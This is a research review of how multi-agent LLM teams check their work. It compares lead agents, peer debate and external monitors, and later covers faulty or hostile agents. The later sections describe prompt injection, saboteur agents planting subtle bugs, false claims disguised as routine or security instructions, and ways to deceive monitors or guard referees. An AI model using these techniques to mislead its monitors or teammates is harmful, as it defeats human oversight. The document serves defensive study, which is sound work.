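A reliable test should be able to overrule a panel's vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with a verification signal, which improved accuracy only where the vote was close. Those cases accounted for 199 of the panel's 569 errors, so even a perfect test with a single vote would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

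### A proof search that could approve nothing

Even good reviewers help little if the system combines their verdicts badly. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes agents that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what share of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost.

No software could check the agents' informal proofs, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as verifiers. A proof passed only if all three approved it. If a verifier crashed or returned unreadable output, the system recorded a rejection. Each rule was cautious by itself, but together they meant one faulty verifier could block every proof.

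Over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, 12 attempted proofs reached the verifiers. Ten of the 36 reviews, all from Claude, contained no judgement because eight were unreadable and two were connection errors. As a result, 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed, however good they were. The system raised no alarm, and its records looked the same as those of a unanimous rejection.

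However, the verifiers' disagreements were useful. In three cases, Gemini approved a proof that GPT rejected, so a system with only Gemini as verifier would have announced a solution in each. No expert has judged these proofs, and Xu, Zheng and Han didn't test whether a second check by the same model would have worked as well.

The rejected proofs caused a second problem. After each review, another component searched both the proof and the critiques for *lemmas*, small results that later agents could reuse, and stored them in a library. Of the 93 lemmas stored, 24 (26%) came from critiques. Even if the critiques were correct, these lemmas had lost their context. For example, a verifier worked out what a proof's faulty equation would imply, and the system stored the result without noting that the equation came from a rejected proof. Of the 1,469 answers agents received from the library, 174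 (12%) cited at least one lemma from a critique. Xu, Zheng and Han didn't measure whether this damaged later proofs.

They recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and reporting it at once, so that the system could retry the check or call another verifier. They also suggest labelling each stored statement with its origin, or storing nothing from critiques. The same precautions apply to any team whose agents share a memory. If the coder writes "if the subsidy ended in 2019, it had no effect" while objecting to that date, the system shouldn't store only "it had no effect".

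### Specialist knowledge and faulty inputs

Peers can catch some errors that an external monitor may miss, because they use each other's results. Suppose the searcher reports 900,000 installations in a region because it counted panels instead of households. The figure looks plausible to a monitor that reads the message. But when the coder divides it by the number of households in the region, it gets more than one installation per household and can infer that the figure is wrong. The coder may also have information that the statistics office changed its method, which a general-purpose monitor would have no reason to check.

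But teams of agents often waste specialist knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), groups of four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams were 6% to 41% less accurate, in relative terms, than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse.

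Therefore, when an agent objects to a figure with evidence, such as the coder's impossible ratio, no one should use the figure until the searcher has checked it against the source. This is a better rule than counting the coder's objection as one vote in three. The developer should also instruct the coder to test its inputs and object to errors, since it may otherwise stay silent.

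## What comparisons at equal budgets show

Most experiments so far have each tested one kind of check on a different set of tasks, so their results don't show how external monitors, lead agents and peers rank. Ranking them requires testing every design on the same tasks, with the same models and token budget.

The largest study to attempt a comparison at equal budgets covers lead agents and peers but not external monitors. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes the study's first version, which compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations. The revised version has 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The original four cover questions about companies' finances (Finance Agent), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), office tasks (Workbench) and crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft). The revision added bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) and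 command-line work (Terminal-Bench).

### How each team checks its work

Each team has three agents that do the work, and two of the designs add an orchestrator.

- In a *centralized* team, the orchestrator assigns the parts, cross-checks the workers' reasoning and combines their results. It can send the workers out for up to five rounds. This is hierarchical validation.
- In a *decentralized* team, the agents challenge one another's answers over three rounds of debate and then vote. This is peer validation.
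- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator that checks the workers, and the workers can also exchange a limited number of messages.
- In an *independent* team, the agents work alone, and a final step merges their answers without checking them.

| Design | Who checks | Success | Turns per run | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody else | 46.6% | 7.2 | None |
| Centralized | The lead | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
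| Decentralized | Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Hybrid | The lead and peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |
| Independent | Nobody | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |

The overhead figures match the number of extra turns the teams took compared with a single agent. On average, the centralized and decentralized teams took almost four times as many turns as one agent and succeeded about equally often. They did clearly better than the independent teams but also took more than twice as many turns, so the check may not be the only reason for their better results.

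The differences of about a point between the top designs mean little. These averages cover only the first four benchmarks, and the decentralized design's separate scores on those benchmarks average 48.8%, not 47.7%.

### Whether the budgets were equal

The study reports that every design had the same total of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per run on average, but other published figures don't fit this. The single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the study's scale and the centralized team 21.5. Since they succeeded about equally often, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest that the budgets were unequal, since a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the decentralized agents could take 27 between them and the centralized workers 45.

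If the teams did have more tokens to use, their failure to beat a single agent on average is stronger evidence against them, and their better results on some benchmarks are harder to attribute to coordination. The comparison between teams with a lead and teams of peers is fairer, because both used similar numbers of turns and, by the same calculation, similar numbers of tokens.

The runs were also short (about seven turns for a single agent), so the study provides little evidence about errors that stay hidden for dozens of steps.

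### How results depend on the task

The table gives success rates in percent. The last two rows are averages over nine models, each tested on only 20 tasks per benchmark. The independent team's figures in the first four rows are approximate, because they come from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
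| BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Workbench | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| PlanCraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 28 | 32 | 35 |

On Finance Agent, success rose by 80.8% in relative terms with a lead agent and by 74.5% with peers. The questions divide easily, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. The independent team gained 20 percentage points without any checking, and the lead's planning, checking and combining added only about 8 more, so most of the gain probably came from working in parallel or from the larger budget.

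On PlanCraft, success fell by 50.3% with a lead agent and 41.5% with peers. Each crafting action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so the task doesn't split into parts that agents can do separately. In one example, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item in three turns. The team with a lead assigns the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can already see the inventory.

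The decentralized team did better than the centralized one on four of the six benchmarks, mostly by small margins. On Terminal-Bench, the independent team had the highest average, though only by about a point, so unchecked teams don't always do badly.

The results most relevant to the solar team come from a further test on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Single agents averaged 38%, centralized teams 47%, decentralized teams 46% and independent teams 37%. Teams with checks by a lead agent (centralized) or by peers (decentralized) scored 9 to 10 points higher than independent teams, which worked in parallel without checks. Neither kind of checking had a clear advantage over the other.

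On the same benchmark, teams with a weaker lead and stronger workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with the reverse arrangement in each of three model families. The differences are small, but they give no reason to put the best model in the lead role and expect its checks to make up for poor work.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known design rule is that adding agents helps little or not at all once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Above that level, there is less room for improvement, and the overhead of coordination tends to outweigh the gain.

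The published results for the two software benchmarks fit this pattern. The average score of the four team designs was higher than the single agent's in seven of the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45% (all three on SWE-bench Verified and four of six on Terminal-Bench), and in none of the nine where it scored 45% or more. Part of this difference is probably chance. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so its 95% interval extends about 20 points either way. Some single agents therefore scored low through bad luck, and a team would tend to beat them even if it were no better.

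The statistical support is also weaker than it appears. The authors fitted a regression that predicts success from the model, the task and several measures of coordination. The result that passed their strictest tests is the effect of the single agent's score, which by itself shows only that tasks easier for one agent are easier in general. The term that tests whether extra agents help less on those tasks was not significant when the analysis allowed for related results within a benchmark (p = 0.105) or when it corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.084).

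The threshold is therefore a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first, but not a fixed limit. BrowseComp-Plus is an exception in the main results, since the single agent scored only 32% and adding a lead did not improve on that. The regression is also an imperfect guide to architecture. Kim and Liu report that it identified the best design in 87% of unseen configurations, but in the further BrowseComp-Plus test it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, and it was not the best for any of them.

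### Which errors each team made

The authors also sorted errors into four types. A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with another claim or with the agent's own premises. Numerical drift is a calculated figure that differs from the true value by more than 5%. Omitted context means an agent fails to use something the team has already established. A coordination failure is a misread message, a conflict over tasks, or differing beliefs among agents about the current state. The table gives the published rates in percent.

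| Error type | Baseline | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7 | 9.1 | 11.5 | Not reported | 16.8 |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2 | 8.3 | 11.2 | Not reported | 24.1 |
| Coordination failure | None | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 0 |

The lead had its largest advantage over the baseline on omitted context, probably because it sees all the workers' results together. The reported 66.8% reduction compares 8.3% with the top of the baseline range. Compared with the bottom, the reduction is 47%.

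The hybrid team had coordination failures at almost seven times the centralized team's rate, and more numerical drift than the baseline. So a developer who adds peer messages to a team with a lead can't assume that two kinds of checking will catch more errors than one.

The solar team's false date might not appear in this table. The year 2019 is within 0.1% of 2021, so the error wouldn't count as numerical drift, and the rest of the team's reasoning is consistent with the false date.

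### The error amplification figures

The study is often quoted for its error amplification figures, which are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. Kim and Liu describe the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and they say the orchestrator limits the spread of errors. The 17.2 figure does not by itself show that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

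That can't be right. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The revised paper puts the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the pooled success rates give similar or lower values:

| | Independent | Decentralized | Hybrid | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published error amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
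| Team's failure rate ÷ single agent's | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

For example, the independent team's ratio is (1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 1.18. These figures are averages, and the ratio varies widely between tasks. It is 0.57 for centralized teams on Finance Agent and 1.92 for independent teams on PlanCraft, but no result is close to 17.

The gap arises because the two rows measure different things. The first version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The revised version keeps the numbers but describes them as estimates from analyzing the tokens in the traces. A trace can contain many more errors without a matching rise in failed tasks, because agents may correct some errors and others may not affect the answer.

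The figures are puzzling even as a measure of how errors spread. Independent teams have the highest value, although their agents exchange no messages and so can't pass mistakes to one another. The figures also differ greatly from the paper's separate measure of factual errors, which found that teams with a lead or peer debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

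Error amplification had no significant main effect in the regression. Its interaction with the number of tools was significant in the first version (p = 0.007) but not in the revised one (p = 0.332). The regression couldn't have separated the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the designs, because each design has one fixed value for amplification and one for each of the other coordination measures.

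*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a paper by other researchers, builds on the ratio reading. It defines amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's, and cites the 17.2 and 4.4 to support a formula for how often a lead detects errors. If errors are rare and independent, the ratio of the two figures, 3.9, would mean that a lead catches about 74% of them. A developer shouldn't use 74% as a catch rate, because the pooled results show only that centralized teams failed 15% less often than independent ones, and the centralized teams had more turns.

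### Other comparisons at matched budgets

Smaller studies also suggest that extra tokens explain much of what teams appear to gain. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared several team designs with a single agent on questions that require several linked facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the single agent did as well or better in all three model families. The paper argues from information theory that a message can't contain more information about the answer than its writer had, and may contain less. This argument applies to a team that divides up information one agent could have read, so it doesn't rule out gains from a checker that looks up new evidence.

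The same study found that token limits set through a provider's interface don't always control how much computation a model does. A fair comparison therefore requires recording actual use as well as setting a limit.

*An Exact Generate* (2026) tested small models in many team designs, and no design was best for every model. A single agent adapted to use up to ten times as many tokens gained 9.2 points. On average, the best team design only matched that gain, even though it used more tokens and the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

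Rankings can also change with the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks under three token limits. With 1,000 tokens, choosing the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, a pair in which one agent proposes and another reviews solved 62%, and a single agent that revises its own work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, choosing among separate attempts solved 78%, the pair 91% and the single agent 93%. With 20,000 tokens, the pair and the single agent both solved nearly all the tasks, so the tasks were too easy at that limit to test whether a second agent's review is worthwhile.

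The most favourable result for teams, and one of the most carefully reported, comes from *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*. It compared a team with a single agent, which was given a longer prompt and worked examples so that both used similar numbers of tokens. The team scored 83.0% and the single agent 76.5%. Because the pilot had only 40 cases, the result counted as inconclusive under a rule registered in advance.

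Only one of these smaller comparisons tests both a led team and a team of peers on practical work. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tested a single agent, a team led by an orchestrator and a team of peers on nine factory problems. The peers used the fewest tokens and did well when a fault was confined to one machine module. They did worse when they had to trace a fault across several agents' areas, because no agent could replan the whole job. This supports giving one agent an overall view, but that agent could be a lead or an external monitor.

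### Why none of this tests an external monitor

In the Google study, the centralized lead plans the work, assigns it, checks it and combines the results, so any of these jobs could explain a team's success. Replacing the lead's check with an external monitor might raise the score because the monitor has an independent view, or lower it because the monitor lacks the lead's knowledge of the plan. The study has no data on either possibility.

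As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare all three designs on the same long tasks. The test of SupervisorAgent against AWorld's Guard compared two external monitors. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, applying several kinds of verifier to six multi-agent frameworks, either after each agent's output or after each round of work. However, the verifier scores several possible continuations and the system keeps the best, so the study compares outside verifiers with one another, not with checks by a lead agent or peers.

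### Measuring what an intervention changes

A fair comparison needs a way to separate the effect of a check from the effect of a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, provide one for external supervisors. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Ordinary code decides whether the final state is right. The test works in four steps:

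1. A supervisor reads a recorded run. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it either lets the action proceed or replaces it. It can intervene once per run and doesn't know how the run ended.
2. The system restores the exact state before that action, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times.
3. As a placebo, the system restores the same state five more times but repeats the agent's original action.
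4. The supervisor's effect is the success rate in step 2 minus the success rate in step 3.

As a placebo control, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a supervisor that had no effect would have seemed to rescue more than a quarter of the failures.

The table shows the results on 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed.

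| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs, in points | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 |

Every supervisor interrupted nearly all the failing runs, but even the best raised the success rate of those runs by less than half. GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with a gain of 45.2 points, when Canale and Soulis told it that a run had failed and let it read the whole trace. In live use, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

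These gains are larger than a developer should expect in ordinary use, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom recovered from after a restart. But the runs averaged 66 steps, so the method works on tasks longer than the solar team's.

### An experiment that would compare all three

The experiment should vary only who does the checking. Every version should have the same planner dividing the work and combining the results, with the same workers, models and tools.

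| Version | Who checks | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nobody | Nothing |
| More attempts | Nobody, but the team can spend the spare tokens | Nothing |
| Random interruptions | Nobody, but agents sometimes get a request to look again | Nothing |
| Lead | The planner | Workers' reports and attached evidence |
| Peers | The worker that will use the result | The same reports, plus its own work |
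| Monitor, narrow view | A separate agent | Exactly what the planner reads |
| Monitor, full view | A separate agent | The whole trace |

The most important part of the design is its two monitors, one with a narrow view and one with a full view. Comparing the lead with the narrow monitor would show whether having written the plan helps or hurts the checker. Comparing the two monitors would show the value of seeing more. If the experiment had only the full-view monitor and it won, we couldn't tell whether independence or extra information was the reason.

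Every checker should have the same permitted actions, such as returning a piece of work with a reason, at most twice. Each check should block the next step so differences in timing don't affect the result. All versions should have the same limit on total tokens, including those the checker reads, and researchers should test at least two limits. A checker that reads more can make fewer checks within the limit, so a second analysis should hold the number of checks constant, much as Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared their checking rules at equal rates.

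The tasks should take at least 40 steps, in an environment that researchers can restore exactly, and code should be able to grade the results. For research like the solar team's, this means working from saved copies of web pages. Half the tasks should divide easily into parts and half should require steps in a strict order, because the Google study found opposite results for the two kinds. At least one model should succeed on well under 45% of the tasks when working alone, and another on well over 45%.

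Complete runs would show which version succeeds most often, and a second part would use replay to explain why. Researchers would plant an error in a saved run, then let each checker continue from the same state, alongside a placebo. The errors should include a false fact, a loop, an agent leaving its role and a mistaken plan. The lead might be the worst at catching its own mistaken plan, and comparing it with the narrow monitor would show whether a fresh reader does better with the same information.

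Successful and failed runs should come from the same models in the same proportions. In Canale and Soulis's test, all the failures came from three weaker models and 18 of the 25 successes came from a stronger one, so a supervisor could in principle have guessed the outcome from the agent's style. They found no sign of this in follow-up checks, but matching the proportions would remove the doubt.

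The experiment would need about 310 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two of the three main designs. This assumes that two designs give different outcomes on 30% of tasks, and it allows for three comparisons. With 40 tasks and a single comparison, the difference would have to be about 24 points to have the same chance of being detected. At 700,000 tokens per run, 310 tasks in seven versions would use about 1.5 billion tokens for each model and token limit. A group that can't use that many tokens could leave out the monitor with the full view, since only the narrow monitor allows a fair comparison with the lead.

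## Checks when an agent is faulty or hostile

An agent may keep making errors because of a bad instruction or a broken tool, or because an attacker controls it. One common method of attack is *prompt injection*, in which a web page, file or message contains text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Catch rates for ordinary mistakes are a poor guide to either case, because a broken tool can produce the same error at every step and a hostile agent can choose errors that a checker tends to miss.

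Checks by peers, leads and external monitors each have a different weakness when an agent is faulty or hostile. Peers may believe the faulty agent, since models often give up correct answers when other agents disagree. A compromised lead can give every worker a harmful assignment and then approve the results. An external monitor has to read text that an attacker may have written, and if it is the team's only check, an attacker who deceives it faces no other.

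### One faulty agent in six systems

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. They tested the systems on programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. They made agents faulty in two ways. One was to rewrite an agent's role description so that it did its job but slipped in subtle errors. The other was to leave the agent alone and corrupt its messages, by default a fifth of the lines in each. This early experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

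| Structure | Systems | How the agents communicate | Average drop in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | One agent directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | As equals, in both directions | 10.5 |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but the advantage may come more from duplicated work than from having an agent in charge. In MAD, a judge reads arguments from two debaters, so if one is faulty, the judge can still use the other's answer. The linear systems have no such backup because only one agent writes the program.

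A hierarchy also offers little protection when the agent giving directions is faulty. On 50 arithmetic questions, AgentVerse scored 16% with a faulty solver, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% (one correct answer) with a faulty solver and planner.

### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues then tested two remedies. *Challenger*, a form of peer validation, adds an instruction to every agent's role to dispute messages that look wrong. *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors. It is close to an external monitor, except that it makes corrections itself.

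The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that Self-collaboration, a linear team of three, solved.

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Inspector did better against the rewritten role and Challenger against corrupted messages, so this test gives no reason to prefer either in general. Using both worked best in each case, though against the rewritten role the combination solved only one more problem than Inspector alone.

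The paper's summary claims that the remedies recover "up to 96.4%" of errors. The figure is actually the share of the lost score that the two remedies together restored in the best case:

(75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

This figure is not the share of errors the team caught, because a team can miss an error that doesn't affect the final answer, or catch one and fail to repair it. The same calculation gives 93.2% for corrupted messages.

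Self-collaboration runs its programs through a compiler. Injected syntax errors lowered its score by less than a point, but semantic errors lowered it by 35 points. A mechanical test can therefore be very reliable for the errors it covers but useless for other errors. In another example, an agent noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same program once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

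### Tests with newer models

Newer models have made a faulty agent more dangerous but repair more effective. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear team of agents modelled on MetaGPT. An engineer agent with malicious instructions planted subtle bugs. In the basic version, a tester reported on the program but no agent acted on the report. The other version added a "fixer" at the end of the line, which used the report to repair the program. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The table shows the percentage of 164 problems solved.

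| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1 | 60.4 | 81.1 |

As saboteur, the smallest model did no measurable damage because it could barely write programs. The largest Qwen model lowered the team's score by 53.7 points without a fixer and by 0.6 points with one. This suggests that linear teams did badly in the earlier experiment mainly because nobody corrected the work, rather than because of the linear structure. However, the problems were short, the fixer was always honest, and the saboteur didn't adapt to it. McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs in large programs to be harder to find.

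Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied accidental faults in messages, such as lost or incomplete reports, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two recent Qwen models. Their flat team sends a second copy of the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision, and five of the six faults in the main test struck the handoff that this copy bypasses. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with only 3.2% for the hierarchical team. When Zhou and colleagues disrupted earlier messages, the flat team had almost no advantage. The main result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but in both studies the more resilient team gave its final decision-maker a second source.

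Many of the failures were also hard to notice. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% raised no immediate alarm, and the figure was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. In one example, a verifier accepted a well-formed message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

### How one false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in six multi-agent frameworks, each with three or four agents. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The paper identifies three weaknesses.

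The first is amplification. When the claim started with the first agent, every agent in five of the frameworks eventually adopted it, as did 89% of agents in the sixth. Some of these teams had a reviewer, but the claim was in the first agent's basic instructions, which a model has good reason to trust. In a separate test, Xie, Zhu and colleagues sent false claims as ordinary messages. Plain claims rarely reached the final result, but claims disguised as routine instructions or security precautions reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where they reached it in 32% to 52%.

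The second weakness is dependence on the lead agent, which can contain a worker's errors but not its own. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a claim planted in the lead agent reached every agent. A claim planted in a worker reached an average of 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

The third is inertia, meaning that late corrections have more faulty work to overcome. When a correction came at step 2, agents had already incorporated the false claim into an average of 1.0 round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This measure grows as a correction is delayed, so it shows that more work needs repair, but not that agents become harder to correct.

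Xie, Zhu and colleagues model the spread as a contagion. Let β be the chance that a message containing the claim persuades its reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Let ρ measure how densely the agents are connected. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom.) A claim that few agents hold will gain ground if

βρ > δ

For a LangGraph team with a lead and three workers, ρ is √3 (1.73). The fitted values were β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08, so βρ is 0.73, which exceeds δ, and the claim spreads. If all four agents read one another, ρ is 3. The condition doesn't work for one-way chains. Their ρ is 0, so it predicts no sustained growth, but the claim reached 89% to 100% of agents in the two chains tested. Xie, Zhu and colleagues call the condition a heuristic.

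*ResMAS* (2026) found that teams became more resilient to random agent failures as the number of agents and links increased. If agents fail independently, more links give each one more messages from working agents. But more links also give a persuasive false claim more ways to spread.

### Recording where claims come from

The defence that Xie, Zhu and colleagues propose sits between the agents and works on individual claims:

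1. A language model splits each message into single claims.
2. A small model compares each claim with a *lineage graph*, which records earlier claims, their sources and whether anything has confirmed them.
3. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. Claims that contradict confirmed ones go back to the author with the evidence against them.
4. The remaining claims are uncertain. The fastest setting lets them through with a warning label and never counts them as confirmed. The balanced setting looks for outside evidence if the claim comes from an influential agent, such as a lead, and the strict setting does so for every uncertain claim.

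Agents get a limited number of attempts to rewrite a message, after which the system removes any claims that still contradict the confirmed record.

In LangGraph, the defence cut the share of agents holding the claim at the end from 80% to 18% with the fastest setting and to 4% with the strict one. In AutoGen, it cut the share from 76% to 17% and 8%, respectively.

The next table gives average results for disguised claims in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. A result is usable if it is finished and free of the false claim. The token and time figures are averages over successful runs with either disguised or plain claims, while those for no defence come from a separate test.

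| Defence | False claim kept out | Usable result | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Not reported | 7,000 | 41 |
| Authors check their own messages | 6% | 6% | 13,000 | 92 |
| Lineage graph, fastest | 86% | 84% | 21,000 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 90% | 89% | 31,000 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 93% | 91% | 58,000 | 218 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 69% | 1% | 20,000 | 99 |
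| A guard on who may act next | 68% | 2% | 13,000 | 65 |

The last two defences kept the claim out of most results but nearly always prevented the team from finishing. A developer who measured only blocked attacks would have thought they worked fairly well.

The paper's headline figure, that the lineage graph prevents infection in at least 89% of runs, includes plain claims that rarely spread even without the defence. Results were weaker in LangGraph, where the fastest setting blocked only 58% of claims disguised as routine instructions. That setting still used about three times as many tokens as running with no defence, and the strict setting used about eight times as many.

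Blocking was essential. When Xie, Zhu and colleagues removed it but left the detection steps running, the system kept out only 3% of false claims and used 35,000 tokens per run.

For the solar team, the false date would count as uncertain, since no confirmed information supports or contradicts it. The fastest setting would pass it on with a warning. The balanced setting probably would too, because the searcher isn't a lead. Only the strict setting would search for evidence, and it would need access to the right page. For this step, the experiments used a purpose-built knowledge base, which a team doing new research wouldn't have.

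### Turning a policy into rules

A lineage graph checks whether claims are true, but an agent can also do harm with true information, for example by publishing a password. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, replace a single guard model with four components that check messages and actions against a written policy. Before deployment, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which a person can review. For example, "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

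¬(sensitive ∧ public)

This means that "the content is sensitive" and "the action makes it public" must not both be true.

| Proposed action | Sensitive? | Public? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a file that contains an access key | True | True | No |
| Publish the file after removing the key | False | True | Yes |
| Save the key in a private folder | True | False | Yes |

When the agent tries the first action, a *state tracker* marks both statements as true. A *threat watcher* updates a score for how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been. A *policy verifier* applies the rule and finds a violation, and a *referee* makes the final decision. If the referee blocks the action, it tells the agent why, so the agent can remove the key and try again.

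Yang and colleagues compared QuadSentinel with two single guards, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, and with putting the policy in the agent's prompt. The first two columns of figures are from tests on web tasks for businesses. The last two show the extra tokens and time used on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, as a percentage of what the agents used without a guard.

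| Guard | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 77.9% | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GuardAgent | 84.0% | 6.6% | 266% | 124% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.4% | 186% | 62% |
| QuadSentinel | 93.6% | 3.4% | 95% | 33% |

QuadSentinel also caught 10 percentage points more of the unsafe actions than ShieldAgent. But the web tasks used a single agent, so they don't test how well either system guards a team. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel guarded a team while the single guards protected a lone model, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable.

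On AgentHarm, where half of the cases were harmful, QuadSentinel caught 85.2% of the harmful cases with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. At these rates, if only 1% of actions in real use were harmful, about 27% of its blocks would be correct.

A small model judges each case first, and a stronger model, the referee, reviews any decision to block. Without the referee, the system caught every harmful case but also blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones. The published rates correspond to 88 cases of each kind, so adding the referee removed 28 of 30 false alarms but let 13 harmful cases through. Fewer false alarms may be worth the missed cases when an agent is searching the web, but not when it could publish passwords.

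The rules are also less strict than they appear. Language models decide whether "sensitive" and "public" apply, and the referee can allow an action flagged as a violation. In one of the paper's examples, the tracker wrongly marks a temporary file as critical and the referee sensibly allows its deletion. An attacker who deceived the referee could get a harmful deletion approved the same way. The system can also miss harm that the policy doesn't mention, such as an agent filling a disk with empty files.

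### Protecting the monitor

No agent should be able to change the monitor's instructions, rules or records. QuadSentinel keeps its prompts fixed, verifies its rules when it starts, and passes the agents' text to its models only as labelled data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that well-crafted text could still deceive those models.

The agents need separate permissions too. The solar team's searcher has to read web pages, which makes it the agent most exposed to prompt injection, but it doesn't need to send email or edit the coder's data. Without those permissions, a searcher taken over by an attacker could still give the other agents false information but couldn't delete their work. Shared memory needs similar limits. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that compromise is much harder to roll back once it involves memory that several agents use.

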